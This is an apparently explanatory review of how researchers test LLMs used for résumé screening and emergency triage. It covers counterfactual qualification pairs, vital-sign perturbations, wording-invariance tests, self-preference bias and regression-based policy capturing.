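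The nurse practitioner cases came from ten job postings on LinkedIn and Indeed. Across all nine models, correct selection was 6 percentage points lower on these cases than on software jobs. Castleman and colleagues took the real résumés from Reddit, where job seekers had posted them. On those résumés, correct selection fell by 9 points. Abstentions account for all of this second drop. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, no model picked the weaker candidate in more than about 1% of the real pairs. The résumés were also only partly real, because the researchers added any missing required qualifications, made the usual edits and then had the text reworded.

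### Newer models

Roy, Majumdar and Deb's *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) is the closest to a rerun on newer models. They used the same approach to have GPT-5.6 write 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. In one of the six output formats they tested, the model scores each résumé on its own out of 100.

Removing one required qualification lowered the average score for 11 to 14 of the 14 jobs, depending on the model, and removing three lowered it for 13 or 14. If scores moved at random, the average would fall for about 7 jobs. The models responded less reliably to preferred qualifications. Adding one raised the average score for 8 to 13 jobs, and adding three raised Nemotron-3-Ultra's average for only 9. These counts include any change in the right direction, however small, so they are not comparable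 with the proportions of correct choices above. None of the four models is a leading closed model, and there seems to be no comparable published result for the successors to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Problems with the answer key

The axioms don't cover two candidates who each have something the other lacks, and most real comparisons are probably of that kind. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications and each applicant has each one with probability 1/2, independently. The chance that one applicant's qualifications strictly contain the other's is 2 × (0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰), or about 11%. Real qualifications tend to go together, which would raise the figure. But a screener would still often have to weigh, for example, a certificate against two more years of experience, and a perfect score on nested pairs doesn't show that it can do this.

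In some of the constructed pairs, the stronger candidate also lacks qualifications that the weaker one has. In an example from Castleman and colleagues, the stronger candidate for a product manager job gains experience with AI tools and a relevant degree in computer science. To make room, the LLM removed her business degree and a line about managing vendors' budgets and service agreements. Someone hiring a product manager could reasonably prefer the original.

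In another published example, the job requires a "BS/MS/PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience." One candidate has a computer science degree from Harvard and the other lists no education. Seven of eight models abstained, and the study counts all seven as wrong. But the posting accepts experience instead of a degree, so abstaining was sensible if the second candidate had enough experience.

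Flaws in the answer key matter most for the best models, because they make so few errors. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor flaws. If the unchecked pairs had flaws at the same rate, about 5% of them would be flawed, slightly more than the 4% of pairs that Claude Sonnet 4 failed. Roy and colleagues asked experts in each field to compare base résumés with edited versions, with the edits highlighted, and 79.6% of the 186 judgments matched the intended order. The best models in Castleman and colleagues' study agreed with its answer key more often than that. The two studies used different résumés, but the comparison suggests that a high score partly reflects reading the job description more literally than a human expert would.

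#### Unequal importance

Castleman and colleagues treat all relevant attributes as equally important. The strict-preference axiom doesn't need this assumption, because an extra qualification makes a candidate better however little it matters, provided it never counts against anyone. But k does need it, because k = 1 can mean a missing nursing license or a missing "passion for technology". The average gives both errors the same weight, even though overlooking the missing license might send an unlicensed person to an interview and overlooking the missing passion does little harm.

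In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model that Roy and colleagues tested, the three required qualifications had different effects on the score. For a backend engineer, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points when the résumé lost its evidence of database work, 11 for programming interfaces and 4 for automated testing. Weighting the qualifications differently could be good judgment. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its score by 2 points when the résumé no longer showed testing experience, which is hard to defend because the posting requires it.

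#### Résumés written by LLMs

Scores also depend on which LLM wrote the résumés. At k = 2, GPT-4o mini picked the stronger candidate in 90% of Gemini's pairs but only 74% of Claude's. The models didn't consistently do better on résumés from their own maker, so favoritism is an unlikely explanation. Claude may have worked its edits into the text more smoothly, making them harder to spot. Human applicants describe their skills less directly than either LLM, and they don't work only from the employer's list of qualifications.

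#### Ties

How often a model abstains on ties depends partly on how readily it abstains in general. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on ties and zero on unequal pairs. Comparing abstention rates on ties and unequal pairs is therefore more informative. On software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of ties and 26% of unequal pairs, so it could usually tell them apart. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18% of ties and 12% of unequal pairs, so a difference in qualifications barely affected whether it declared a tie.

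An employer can unintentionally change how often a model abstains, on both ties and unequal pairs, by rewording the prompt. Castleman and colleagues rephrased their instructions by hand without changing the meaning or the information about the candidates. Gemma 3 12B then correctly abstained on 89% of ties, up from 37%, but it also abstained on 31% of unequal pairs, up from 4%.

A model that chooses between two equally qualified candidates may be responding to something other than race or gender. The two résumés differ in wording, and Chen and Xiao found in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) that wording alone can reverse a choice. If the demographic cue is an award or the presidency of a professional society, the model may be treating one honor as more impressive than the other. A model that declines to choose is also little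 help to an employer with two equal candidates and one interview slot left.

### Whether the scores are conservative or optimistic

Castleman and colleagues describe their scores in ways that are hard to reconcile. When introducing the axioms, they call the scores conservative estimates of real-world validity, because neatly nested qualifications are an idealization. After the test on real résumés, they call the scores optimistic relative to real hiring conditions. In their limitations section, they warn against reading synthetic results as lower bounds on real-world performance. The first description conflicts with the other two because a conservative estimate is normally a lower bound.

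The evidence mostly suggests that results on idealized pairs are optimistic. These pairs are easier than real ones because they involve no trade-offs, and a model that fails to rank a candidate with a certificate above an otherwise identical one without it is unlikely to weigh a certificate correctly against experience. The 9-point drop on real résumés also supports this conclusion.

But the scores may also understate how well models would do in practice. Models lose points for sensible answers when the answer key is wrong, and many real applicants differ by far more than one qualification, so they should be easier to tell apart than a pair at k = 1. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the scores are neither an upper nor a lower bound. They are safer for comparing models. Castleman and colleagues report that the models' order stayed stable across the three sets of cases, but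 this is only roughly true, since Gemma 3 12B was second on software jobs and sixth on real résumés.

### Triage with and without vital signs

Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, ran a clinical version of the adding test. They took 2,000 emergency cases from a large American hospital database and twice asked three Claude models to give each case an ESI level. The first prompt contained basic patient information and a description of the symptoms. The second added temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure.

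Adding vital signs raised exact accuracy only slightly, from 62.2% to 64.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 58.4% to 61.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 57.7% to 59.0% for Claude 3 Haiku. The models gave the same answer with and without vital signs about 86% of the time, averaged across the tasks of choosing a triage level and choosing a medical specialty.

These figures don't establish whether the models neglected the vital signs. Many patients have normal vital signs, which often shouldn't change the triage level. The symptom descriptions came from physicians' notes, so they may already have reflected the measurements. The change in accuracy is also a net figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 2.2 percentage points, or 44 patients. It could have corrected 44 wrong answers and made no new errors, or corrected 144 and made 100 new errors. In the second case, the vital signs would have changed far more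 of its answers, often for the worse.

Claude 3 Haiku's results suggest that the vital signs did spoil some answers. Gaber and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which accepts an answer one level too urgent. Haiku's score on that measure fell from 71.8% to 66.2% when it received the vital signs, even though its exact accuracy rose. It must therefore have made more errors that the lenient measure doesn't accept, most likely undertriage. Perhaps normal readings led the model to rate some seriously ill patients as less urgent than they were.

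These models date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar problem when the information arrives in conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. The first four turns cover the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and later turns cover vital signs and medical history. The models gave an ESI level after the first four turns and at four later points, up to the end of the conversation.

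The models agreed with the correct levels about as well after four turns as at the end of the conversation, and some got worse. When Srirag and colleagues deleted the opening turns, weighted kappa changed by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and the change persisted. Deleting later parts of the conversations made almost no difference. Turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't help most of the models.

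A deletion can have little effect because the rest of the conversation repeats the same information. But when three clinicians could choose how long to wait before assigning a level in a sample of 50 of these conversations, they waited longer than the models and reached kappas of 0.89 to 0.94. The best model reached 0.295. So the conversations contained enough information to get the level right, and the models didn't use it well.

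They did notice at least some of it, as Claude and GPT could list warning signs from the later turns when asked, and found more of them in the sicker patients. In the four open-weight models, however, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by half to five-sixths. This can happen if a model settles on the wrong level early and then becomes more confident in it. The same six models did much better, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.70, when they got the whole case as a structured record, so their trouble with vital signs comes at least partly from the conversational format.

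Researchers use "ablation" to mean either removing an input from a model's prompt or training a new model without it. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) reports the second kind of test, on conventional statistical models retrained without one vital sign at a time. Predictions worsened most without breathing rate or temperature, and relatively little without heart rate. This shows how useful each measurement is when the others are available, but not whether a particular LLM uses it. It does suggest that an LLM could largely ignore heart rate and still rank patients fairly well.

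### Changing one vital sign

Accuracy on real cases reflects how a model uses five measurements at once. To isolate one measurement, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) copied admission notes for 1,001 intensive care patients in *DeVisE* and changed a single number in each copy, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight LLMs then estimated whether each patient would die in the hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. Neither estimate is a triage level, but both should depend on how sick the patient is.

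Each vital sign has a severity scale based on clinical guidelines. For heart rate, 51–90 is normal and scores 0. Rates of 41–50 and 91–110 score −1 and +1, and anything lower or higher scores −2 or +2. The change in severity is

Δs = |severity after| − |severity before|

and the model moves in the correct direction if

sign(predicted risk after − predicted risk before) = sign(Δs)

Going from 89 to 120 gives Δs = 2 − 0 = 2, so the predicted risk of death should rise.

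When predicting death from the original notes, the models moved in the correct direction for 67% of changes on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. They changed their actual prediction, from survival to death or the reverse, only 4% of the time. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also tried notes cut down to little more than vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. With these, the models moved correctly 88% of the time and changed their prediction 22% of the time. The models could evidently recognize some dangerous readings, but gave them much less weight among the other details of a real note.

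Accuracy was a poor guide to how often a model's predictions moved correctly. On the original notes, Phi4-14B had the lowest accuracy for predicting death, 28%, and the highest rate of correct movement, 73%. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 88%, but moved correctly only 65% of the time. On the stripped-down notes its accuracy rose to 93%, which is what a model would get by predicting that everybody survives, since 7% of the patients died. Correct movement is also a limited measure because it ignores the size of the change, so a rise in risk from 30.0% to 30.1% counts as much as a rise to 60%. Phi4-14B's probabilities hardly changed on the original notes.

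#### Why a changed vital sign needs a clinical rule

An extra qualification makes a résumé better by definition, but whether a change in a vital sign is good or bad depends on the starting value and the patient. A fall in heart rate from 130 to 80 is usually an improvement, but a fall from 60 to 35 usually isn't. A rate of 130 is alarming in a resting adult and can be normal in a baby. So before running the test, an evaluator needs a medical reason to expect a particular response from the model, and has to say which patients that expectation applies to.

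The severity scale in *DeVisE* is such a rule, but it treats very low and very high readings as equally severe. A systolic blood pressure of 60 scores the same as one of 150, although the first may mean that the patient is in shock. The rule for length of stay is also doubtful. Sicker patients often stay longer, but those who die early leave intensive care sooner, so a model that shortened its estimate for a patient close to death could be right.

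Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose a stricter procedure. A typical rule in their catalog has the form

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

Here f(x) is the predicted risk for the original patient, x′ is the same patient after a change that should raise the risk, and ε is a small tolerance, set at 0.01. One rule lowers oxygen saturation by five points, and another raises lactate, a sign of poor circulation, above 4 mmol/L. A rule for sepsis raises heart rate and lowers blood pressure together, because the combination is a stronger sign of sepsis than either change alone.

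Wu and colleagues require every rule to cite a clinical guideline and every altered value to be physically possible. They plan to have two or three intensive care physicians review each rule, and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement. They also plan to check hospital data to see whether risk moves in the expected direction. They have not yet done the review or the data check, and their pilot used small statistical models instead of LLMs.

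The ESI could supply similar rules for triage, though weaker ones than an evaluator might want. For example, an adult with abdominal pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3. If the evaluator raises the heart rate from 84 to 118, then under the handbook the nurse should consider a more urgent level but doesn't have to assign one. A model that moves the patient to level 4 has clearly failed, but staying at level 3 is a failure only if clinicians who reviewed this case agree that it should now be level 2.

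The rest of the note also has to fit the new number. If the evaluator lowered the oxygen saturation from 98% to 70% but left in a sentence saying the patient is chatting comfortably, a nurse would suspect a loose sensor and measure again. A model might give the reading little weight for the same reason, but the test would count that as an error.

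## Changing wording and presentation while keeping the facts fixed

One applicant writes that she "configured firewalls for three years", and another that he has "three years' experience configuring firewalls". A screener that scores those two lines differently is responding to something other than experience. An invariance test looks for such responses as follows:

1. The evaluator rewrites a case, or has a program or an LLM rewrite it.
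2. The evaluator checks that no relevant fact has changed.
3. The model judges both versions, and the evaluator counts how often its decision changes.

The expected result is f(x′) = f(x), where f is the model's decision, x the original case and x′ the rewritten one.

Most of the difficulty is in the check in step 2. If a rewrite drops the security certificate, a lower score is correct. When Castleman and colleagues had an LLM reword résumés to make ties, they told it not to add or remove qualifications, to stay within 10% of the original length and to keep the same number of jobs. LLMs don't always follow these instructions, so someone still has to check the result.

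### Four ways to rewrite a résumé

Chen and Xiao used a program for the check. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the skills they require, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote up each of the 102 profiles as a résumé with bullet points, then made four more versions:

- **Verbosity** adds redundant sentences about the same facts.
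- **Structure** turns the bullet points into paragraphs.
- **AI polish** makes the prose more fluent without adding skills.
- **Layout** imitates the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts a résumé from a document.

The program rejected any résumé that lacked a required fact, mentioned a skill the profile didn't support or revealed how qualified the candidate was meant to be. It accepted 505 of the 510 résumés. The study's counts of pairs suggest that the five rejected résumés were all versions of one profile, including its original. If so, the program rejected no rewrite whose original had passed, so either the rewrites were very faithful or the check was lenient. For example, a program can confirm that a date is still present without detecting that it's no longer clear which job the date belongs to.

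Each model scored every résumé separately, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result. The decision between candidates i and j is

D(i, j) = sign(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores. D is +1 if i scores higher, −1 if j does, and 0 if they tie. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change:

Flip rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[Dₐ(i, j) ≠ D₀(i, j)]

D₀ is the decision on the original résumés, and Dₐ is the decision after both candidates' résumés receive the same kind of rewrite, a. M is the number of comparisons (1,000). Validity here is the proportion of unequal pairs in which the better-qualified candidate gets the higher score.

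| Screener | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching, not an LLM) | 0.488 | 4.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the best model at ranking candidates, still changed 29.6% of its decisions when the wording or presentation changed but the facts didn't. Using the prompt format it was trained on had raised its validity from 0.622 to 0.781, but lowered its flip rate only from 35.7% to 29.6%. The same correction doubled Gemma's validity but made it flip more often, so bad prompt formatting doesn't explain the instability.

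All six models that Chen and Xiao tested are small open models from 2024, with roughly two to eight billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much more capable models an employer could use today.

### Interpreting a flip

Chen and Xiao describe flips as reversals, but their formula also counts a tie that becomes a preference, or a preference that becomes a tie. For example, it counts a flip if two applicants both score 7 on their original résumés but score 7 and 8 on the rewritten ones. The share of decisions in which the model switched from one candidate to the other is therefore at most 29.6%, and probably lower. In about a fifth of the pairs, the candidates are equally qualified, so neither order would be wrong.

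A flip can also correct a mistake. Suppose a screener picks the better candidate in 78 of 100 pairs. After a rewrite, it gets 15 of those pairs wrong but corrects 15 of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is still 78%, but its flip rate is 30%. The flips show that the wording affected its decisions, which should worry an employer even though accuracy hasn't changed.

A screener that gives every applicant 7 out of 10 never changes its decision when the wording changes, but it has zero validity. BM25 is a less extreme case. It flips only 4% of decisions because the rewrites mostly keep the phrases it counts, but it fails to pick the better candidate in about half of the unequal pairs.

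### Repeat runs and other baselines

An LLM that samples its tokens at random can change its decision even when the prompt stays the same. If a model flips 20% of its decisions when it judges the same résumés twice and 30% when it judges rewritten ones, the rewriting accounts for only about 10 percentage points. Chen and Xiao don't report any repeat runs on unchanged résumés or say whether their models sampled at random. If the models always took the most likely token, repeat runs would have given nearly identical decisions, so the rewrites caused almost all the flips. If the models sampled at random, an unknown part of the 29.6% is due to chance.

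Measuring the effect of framing requires a baseline, because a model can reach different conclusions when asked the same question twice. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,614 pairs of patients' questions. One question in each pair had a positive framing ("Does X work for Y?") and the other a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). The models received the same clinical trial abstracts with both, and another LLM judged which conclusion each answer supported. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked the positive and negative questions, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. Framing therefore accounts for about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

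The effect was larger when the patient kept pressing the same view over four turns, with agreement of 78.4% for repeated questions and 70.7% for opposite framings. Technical and plain language gave similar results. However, some pairs differ in more than wording. "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work" report opposite opinions from someone who may have examined the patient, and a model could reasonably take that into account.

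If a system involves no random sampling, running it twice gives the same output, so an edit that clearly shouldn't matter can serve as the baseline instead. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of baseline to test four embedding models. These models convert each résumé and job posting into a list of numbers and rank the résumés by how closely their numbers match the posting's. An employer might use one to narrow down a large pile of résumés before a person or a chatbot reads any of them.

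Seshadri and colleagues changed the names on the top five résumés to ones common in another gender or racial group, and measured how many then dropped out of the top five. On average, 45.75% did. Swapping names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another's, had a very similar effect, so the 45.75% figure alone does not show severe discrimination. Formatting could matter even more. For one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 72.76% of the top five.

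Most of the 45.75% therefore seems to come from general instability. Some of it may still be bias, because mistral-embed dropped 63.28% of résumés when a man's name became a woman's, but only 27.93% for the reverse change. The similarity of the LLM-written résumés in the test also inflates these numbers, because a tiny change in a match score could move a résumé down several places. On résumés from a public dataset, changing the spacing had only about half as much effect.

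### Résumés and cover letters written by LLMs

Chen and Xiao gave both candidates in a pair the same rewrite, so their flip rate can't detect a uniform bonus for style. If a screener added two points to every AI-polished résumé, the order within each polished pair would stay the same. In a real applicant pool, some people use an LLM and others don't, so those two points would decide many comparisons between applicants.

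Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the mixed case. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common, and had each of nine LLMs write a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Their measure is

Self-preference bias = P(picks its own) − P(picks the human's)

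After statistical controls for length, tone and other features of the text, the five larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. This bias is the percentage of the time that a model picked its own summary minus the percentage of the time that it picked the human's. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human's 9%.

The models saw only the two summaries in each pair, which described the same candidate but didn't contain the same facts. A quarter of the human summaries had 32 words or fewer, and an LLM that had read the whole résumé could mention skills the applicant had left out. It would be sensible for a model to pick the more informative summary. The statistical controls account for some of this difference, and Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which the LLMs only polished the human summaries, which left less room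 for new facts. The bias was generally smaller in that version, though it still exceeded 90% for some models. Three models that the researchers checked also consistently chose their own summaries even when human raters judged the human summary to be better.

GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time, so part of this effect is probably a preference for LLM prose in general. "Self-preference" may therefore not be quite the right name for it.

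Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut Llama 3.3 70B's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Letting two very small models vote alongside the large one cut GPT-4o's bias to 30%. Much of this drop would occur even if the small models voted at random. They would both vote against the large model a quarter of the time, which would halve its bias to 41%. Random voting would also make the panel worse at choosing between good and bad candidates.

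In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a setup closer to real screening. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of them then scored each application four times, out of ten, so the researchers could measure random variation. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, the scores of strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

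In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which LLM wrote their letters, compared with a baseline in which everyone used the same LLM. This effect is much smaller than Xu and colleagues' percentages suggest, probably because the models in that study saw only a summary. But Pagan and colleagues compared LLMs only with each other, so applicants who write their own letters could be at a greater disadvantage.

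### Rewriting patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested medical advice from language models in *The Medium is the Message*. They collected about 200 patient cases, some written by GPT-4 about cancer patients and some from a medical forum on Reddit, leaving out conditions in which gender matters. They edited each case in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typos or putting everything in capitals. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded, as yes or no, whether each answer, including its own, recommended that the patient manage at home, whether it recommended visiting a clinician, and whether it recommended a test, referral or other medical resource.

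The measure of interest is how much more often a recommendation changes after an edit than after a simple rerun:

Excess shift = (1/n) × Σ 1[T(edited) ≠ T(original)] − (1/n) × Σ 1[T(rerun) ≠ T(original)]

T is the recommendation for a case, and n is the number of cases. The table shows the excess in percentage points for six of the nine edits, averaged over the four models.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
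|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The edits tended to make models recommend less care. On average, they made models about 4 percentage points more likely to wrongly tell patients to manage at home. Overall accuracy didn't change, so other kinds of error must have become less common.

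Some of the edits may have changed more than they were supposed to. In the published examples, a 51-year-old woman asks about a rash. The version with extra spaces also contains the word "male" twice, and the version meant to remove her gender lists her as male. If this also happened in the test data, the spacing edit was partly a gender edit, which would undermine the study's finding that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

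#### Comparing models with people

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are as sensitive to such edits as language models are. They had 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians, and four LLMs answer the same three questions on 800 texts. The texts included 100 patient cases in their original form and with the gender or style changed. Three students judged each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

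They measured stability with mutual information, which reflects how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the edited version:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The mutual information between answers to the original and edited versions was higher for the students than for the models on nearly every question and edit. The researchers conclude that gender and style affect LLMs more than they affect people.

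MedPerturb is a useful set of cases, but this comparison doesn't show that people are steadier than models, because mutual information is also low when someone gives almost everyone the same answer. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. If a model answers yes for the same 98% of patients before and after an edit, none of its answers change, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. Students who answer yes half the time and change a quarter of their answers score 0.19 bits, so they look more stable. Flip rates reported alongside repeat runs would have been more informative.

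### When wording is relevant

The colorful edit had the largest effect in *The Medium is the Message*, and it is also one of the hardest to defend as irrelevant. It makes the woman's question about her rash begin with "Oh god". Severe distress can put a patient at ESI level 2, so a nurse might want to know why she is so upset. The uncertain version says that she *thinks* she has developed a rash, which is weaker evidence that she has one. The model could reasonably change its advice in response to either edit. Capital letters and typos are easier to treat as irrelevant, although a sudden inability to type properly could be a symptom.

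Hiring has the same problem with hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark for LLM hiring evaluations, treats phrases such as "perhaps" and "sort of" as a style that correlates with gender. It describes hedges chosen so that they don't imply a lack of knowledge. This is difficult to achieve because an engineer who says they "might" restart the server has given a different answer from one who says they would.

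Clear writing should matter to an employer hiring a press officer, but mostly not to one hiring a welder. Chen and Xiao applied the same polish to all 17 occupations, which assumes that it is irrelevant to every one. Now that applicants can use LLMs, polished prose may also be better evidence of the software they use than of how well they write. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the job site Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI use made written applications much less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result.

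People can also disagree about whether an attitude is relevant. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes edits that add trust or distrust of AI to an applicant's self-introduction while keeping the other facts the same. An employer whose staff use AI tools all day might consider that attitude relevant, while another might consider it private. One of the study's prompts has the model record this attitude separately from merit, so an employer could see both and decide whether the attitude counts.

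#### Length

Changing the length of a text without changing its content is especially difficult. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes three attempts to make résumés longer or shorter, for instance by adding three bullet points to each job or cutting each job to one sentence. Only 10%, 28% and 48% of the edits passed a quality check, and the researchers dropped all three tests. Adding bullet points or cutting a job to one sentence nearly always adds or removes claims about the applicant.

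Shortening a patient's notes can likewise remove symptoms. For MedPerturb, GPT-4 turned 100 written cases into conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized the conversations. GPT-4 played both parts, and the simulated patient had to answer only the question asked, in a single sentence, so any symptom the simulated doctor didn't ask about could disappear. The medical students recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read the summaries, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The models may have been less easily swayed by format, or the summaries may have lost important facts and the students responded correctly to what was left.

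### Settling the question with experts or rules

One solution is to ask experts whether an edit changes their decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge original and edited cases. Three physicians read each version, and none saw the same case twice. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its accuracy was 10.1 points lower on cases edited to use colorful language. Random variation would affect both versions about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

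The researchers then kept only the cases in which the majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged over four edits to gender and tone, the models' accuracy on these cases still fell:

| Model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer that models respond to wording that shouldn't matter. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the same cases, but that doesn't prove they are more consistent than the models, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' verdict stayed the same. The edits here tended to increase unnecessary care, whereas those in *The Medium is the Message* tended to reduce necessary care. The studies used mostly different models and prompts, so a hospital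 can't assume an unusual writing style will push its own model in a particular direction.

Expert review has random variation. If each physician gives the correct answer 90% of the time, independently, two separate panels of three will reach different majority verdicts on about 5% of cases even when the text is identical. Agreement on a yes-or-no question also doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent. Physicians might send both patients to a clinic but want one seen today and the other next week.

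Alternatively, the evaluator can set a rule for the particular task. For triage, an evaluator could keep the pain score and the nurse's description of the patient's distress the same, and change only the tone of the patient's own words. There would then be little reason under the ESI to change the level, because the note already records how distressed the patient is. For hiring, the evaluator could treat AI polish as irrelevant unless the job description lists writing skills, and in that case leave it out of the invariance test for that job. The evaluator should write these rules down before running the model, because it is easy to find a reason afterward why almost any change in wording might have mattered.

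## Estimating how much weight each input receives

A counterfactual pair measures the effect of one change on one case. It can't tell an employer whether a screener generally gives more weight to skills than to price, or whether the same change would matter as much for a more experienced applicant. A factorial experiment can:

1. The researcher chooses several attributes and a few values for each.
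2. A program writes a profile for every combination of values.
3. The model scores every profile.
4. The researcher uses regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the scores, to estimate each attribute's average effect.

Each value of one attribute appears equally often with each value of the others, so the attributes are uncorrelated. In real applications, experienced freelancers tend to charge more, which makes it hard to separate a model's response to experience from its response to price.

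### A worked example

Suppose a client wants to hire a freelance developer. S is 1 if the freelancer has the required skill, E is 1 if they have enough experience, and P is 1 if their price is over budget. Otherwise each is 0. A model might score the eight possible profiles like this, out of ten:

| Required skill | Enough experience | Score if within budget | Score if over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
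| No | No | 3 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 7 |

A price over budget always subtracts 1 point. The skill adds 2 points for inexperienced freelancers and 4 for experienced ones, so its average effect is 3. Experience adds 1 point without the skill and 3 with it, for an average of 2.

When the effect of one attribute depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. A regression can include a term for it:

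score = α + β₁S + β₂E + β₃P + γ(S × E) + ε

Here α is 3, the score when S, E and P are all 0. The other weights are β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1, β₃ = −1 and γ = 2. The part of the score that the formula doesn't reproduce, ε, is 0 here. A skilled, experienced freelancer within budget gets 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. Including the interaction changes β₁ from the average effect of the skill to its effect for an inexperienced freelancer.

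R² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula reproduces. If the researcher leaves the interaction out of the formula, R² is still 0.93, even though experience raises some freelancers' scores three times as much as others'.

Interactions between inputs are unavoidable in triage. A patient with no pulse is at ESI level 1 regardless of temperature, but a formula that only adds up weighted inputs would let a normal temperature partly offset the missing pulse.

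### Policy capturing and the lens model

Psychologists developed this kind of analysis to study human experts. In *The Conceptual Framework of Psychology* (1952), Egon Brunswik described judgment with a "lens model" that built on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. A person can't observe tomorrow's weather or an applicant's future performance, so they infer it from cues, such as today's temperature or a university degree. A researcher can measure how closely each cue tracks the truth and how closely the person's judgments track the cue. A good judge relies most on the most informative cues.

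Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinicians in *Probabilistic Functioning and the Clinical Method* (1955). Ten psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to an inkblot test, according to *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025). The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' IQ scores was 0.47.

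The use of regression to recover a judge's weights became known as "policy capturing". Ray Christal's *JAN: A Technique for Analyzing Group Judgment* (1968) credits Joe Ward with suggesting it for a single rater, according to the Brunswik Society (2022). Paul Hoffman had already worked out much of the theory in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). In one of his examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight test scores and said that he looked for patterns among them. A formula based on his description, which included interactions between the scores, correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91.

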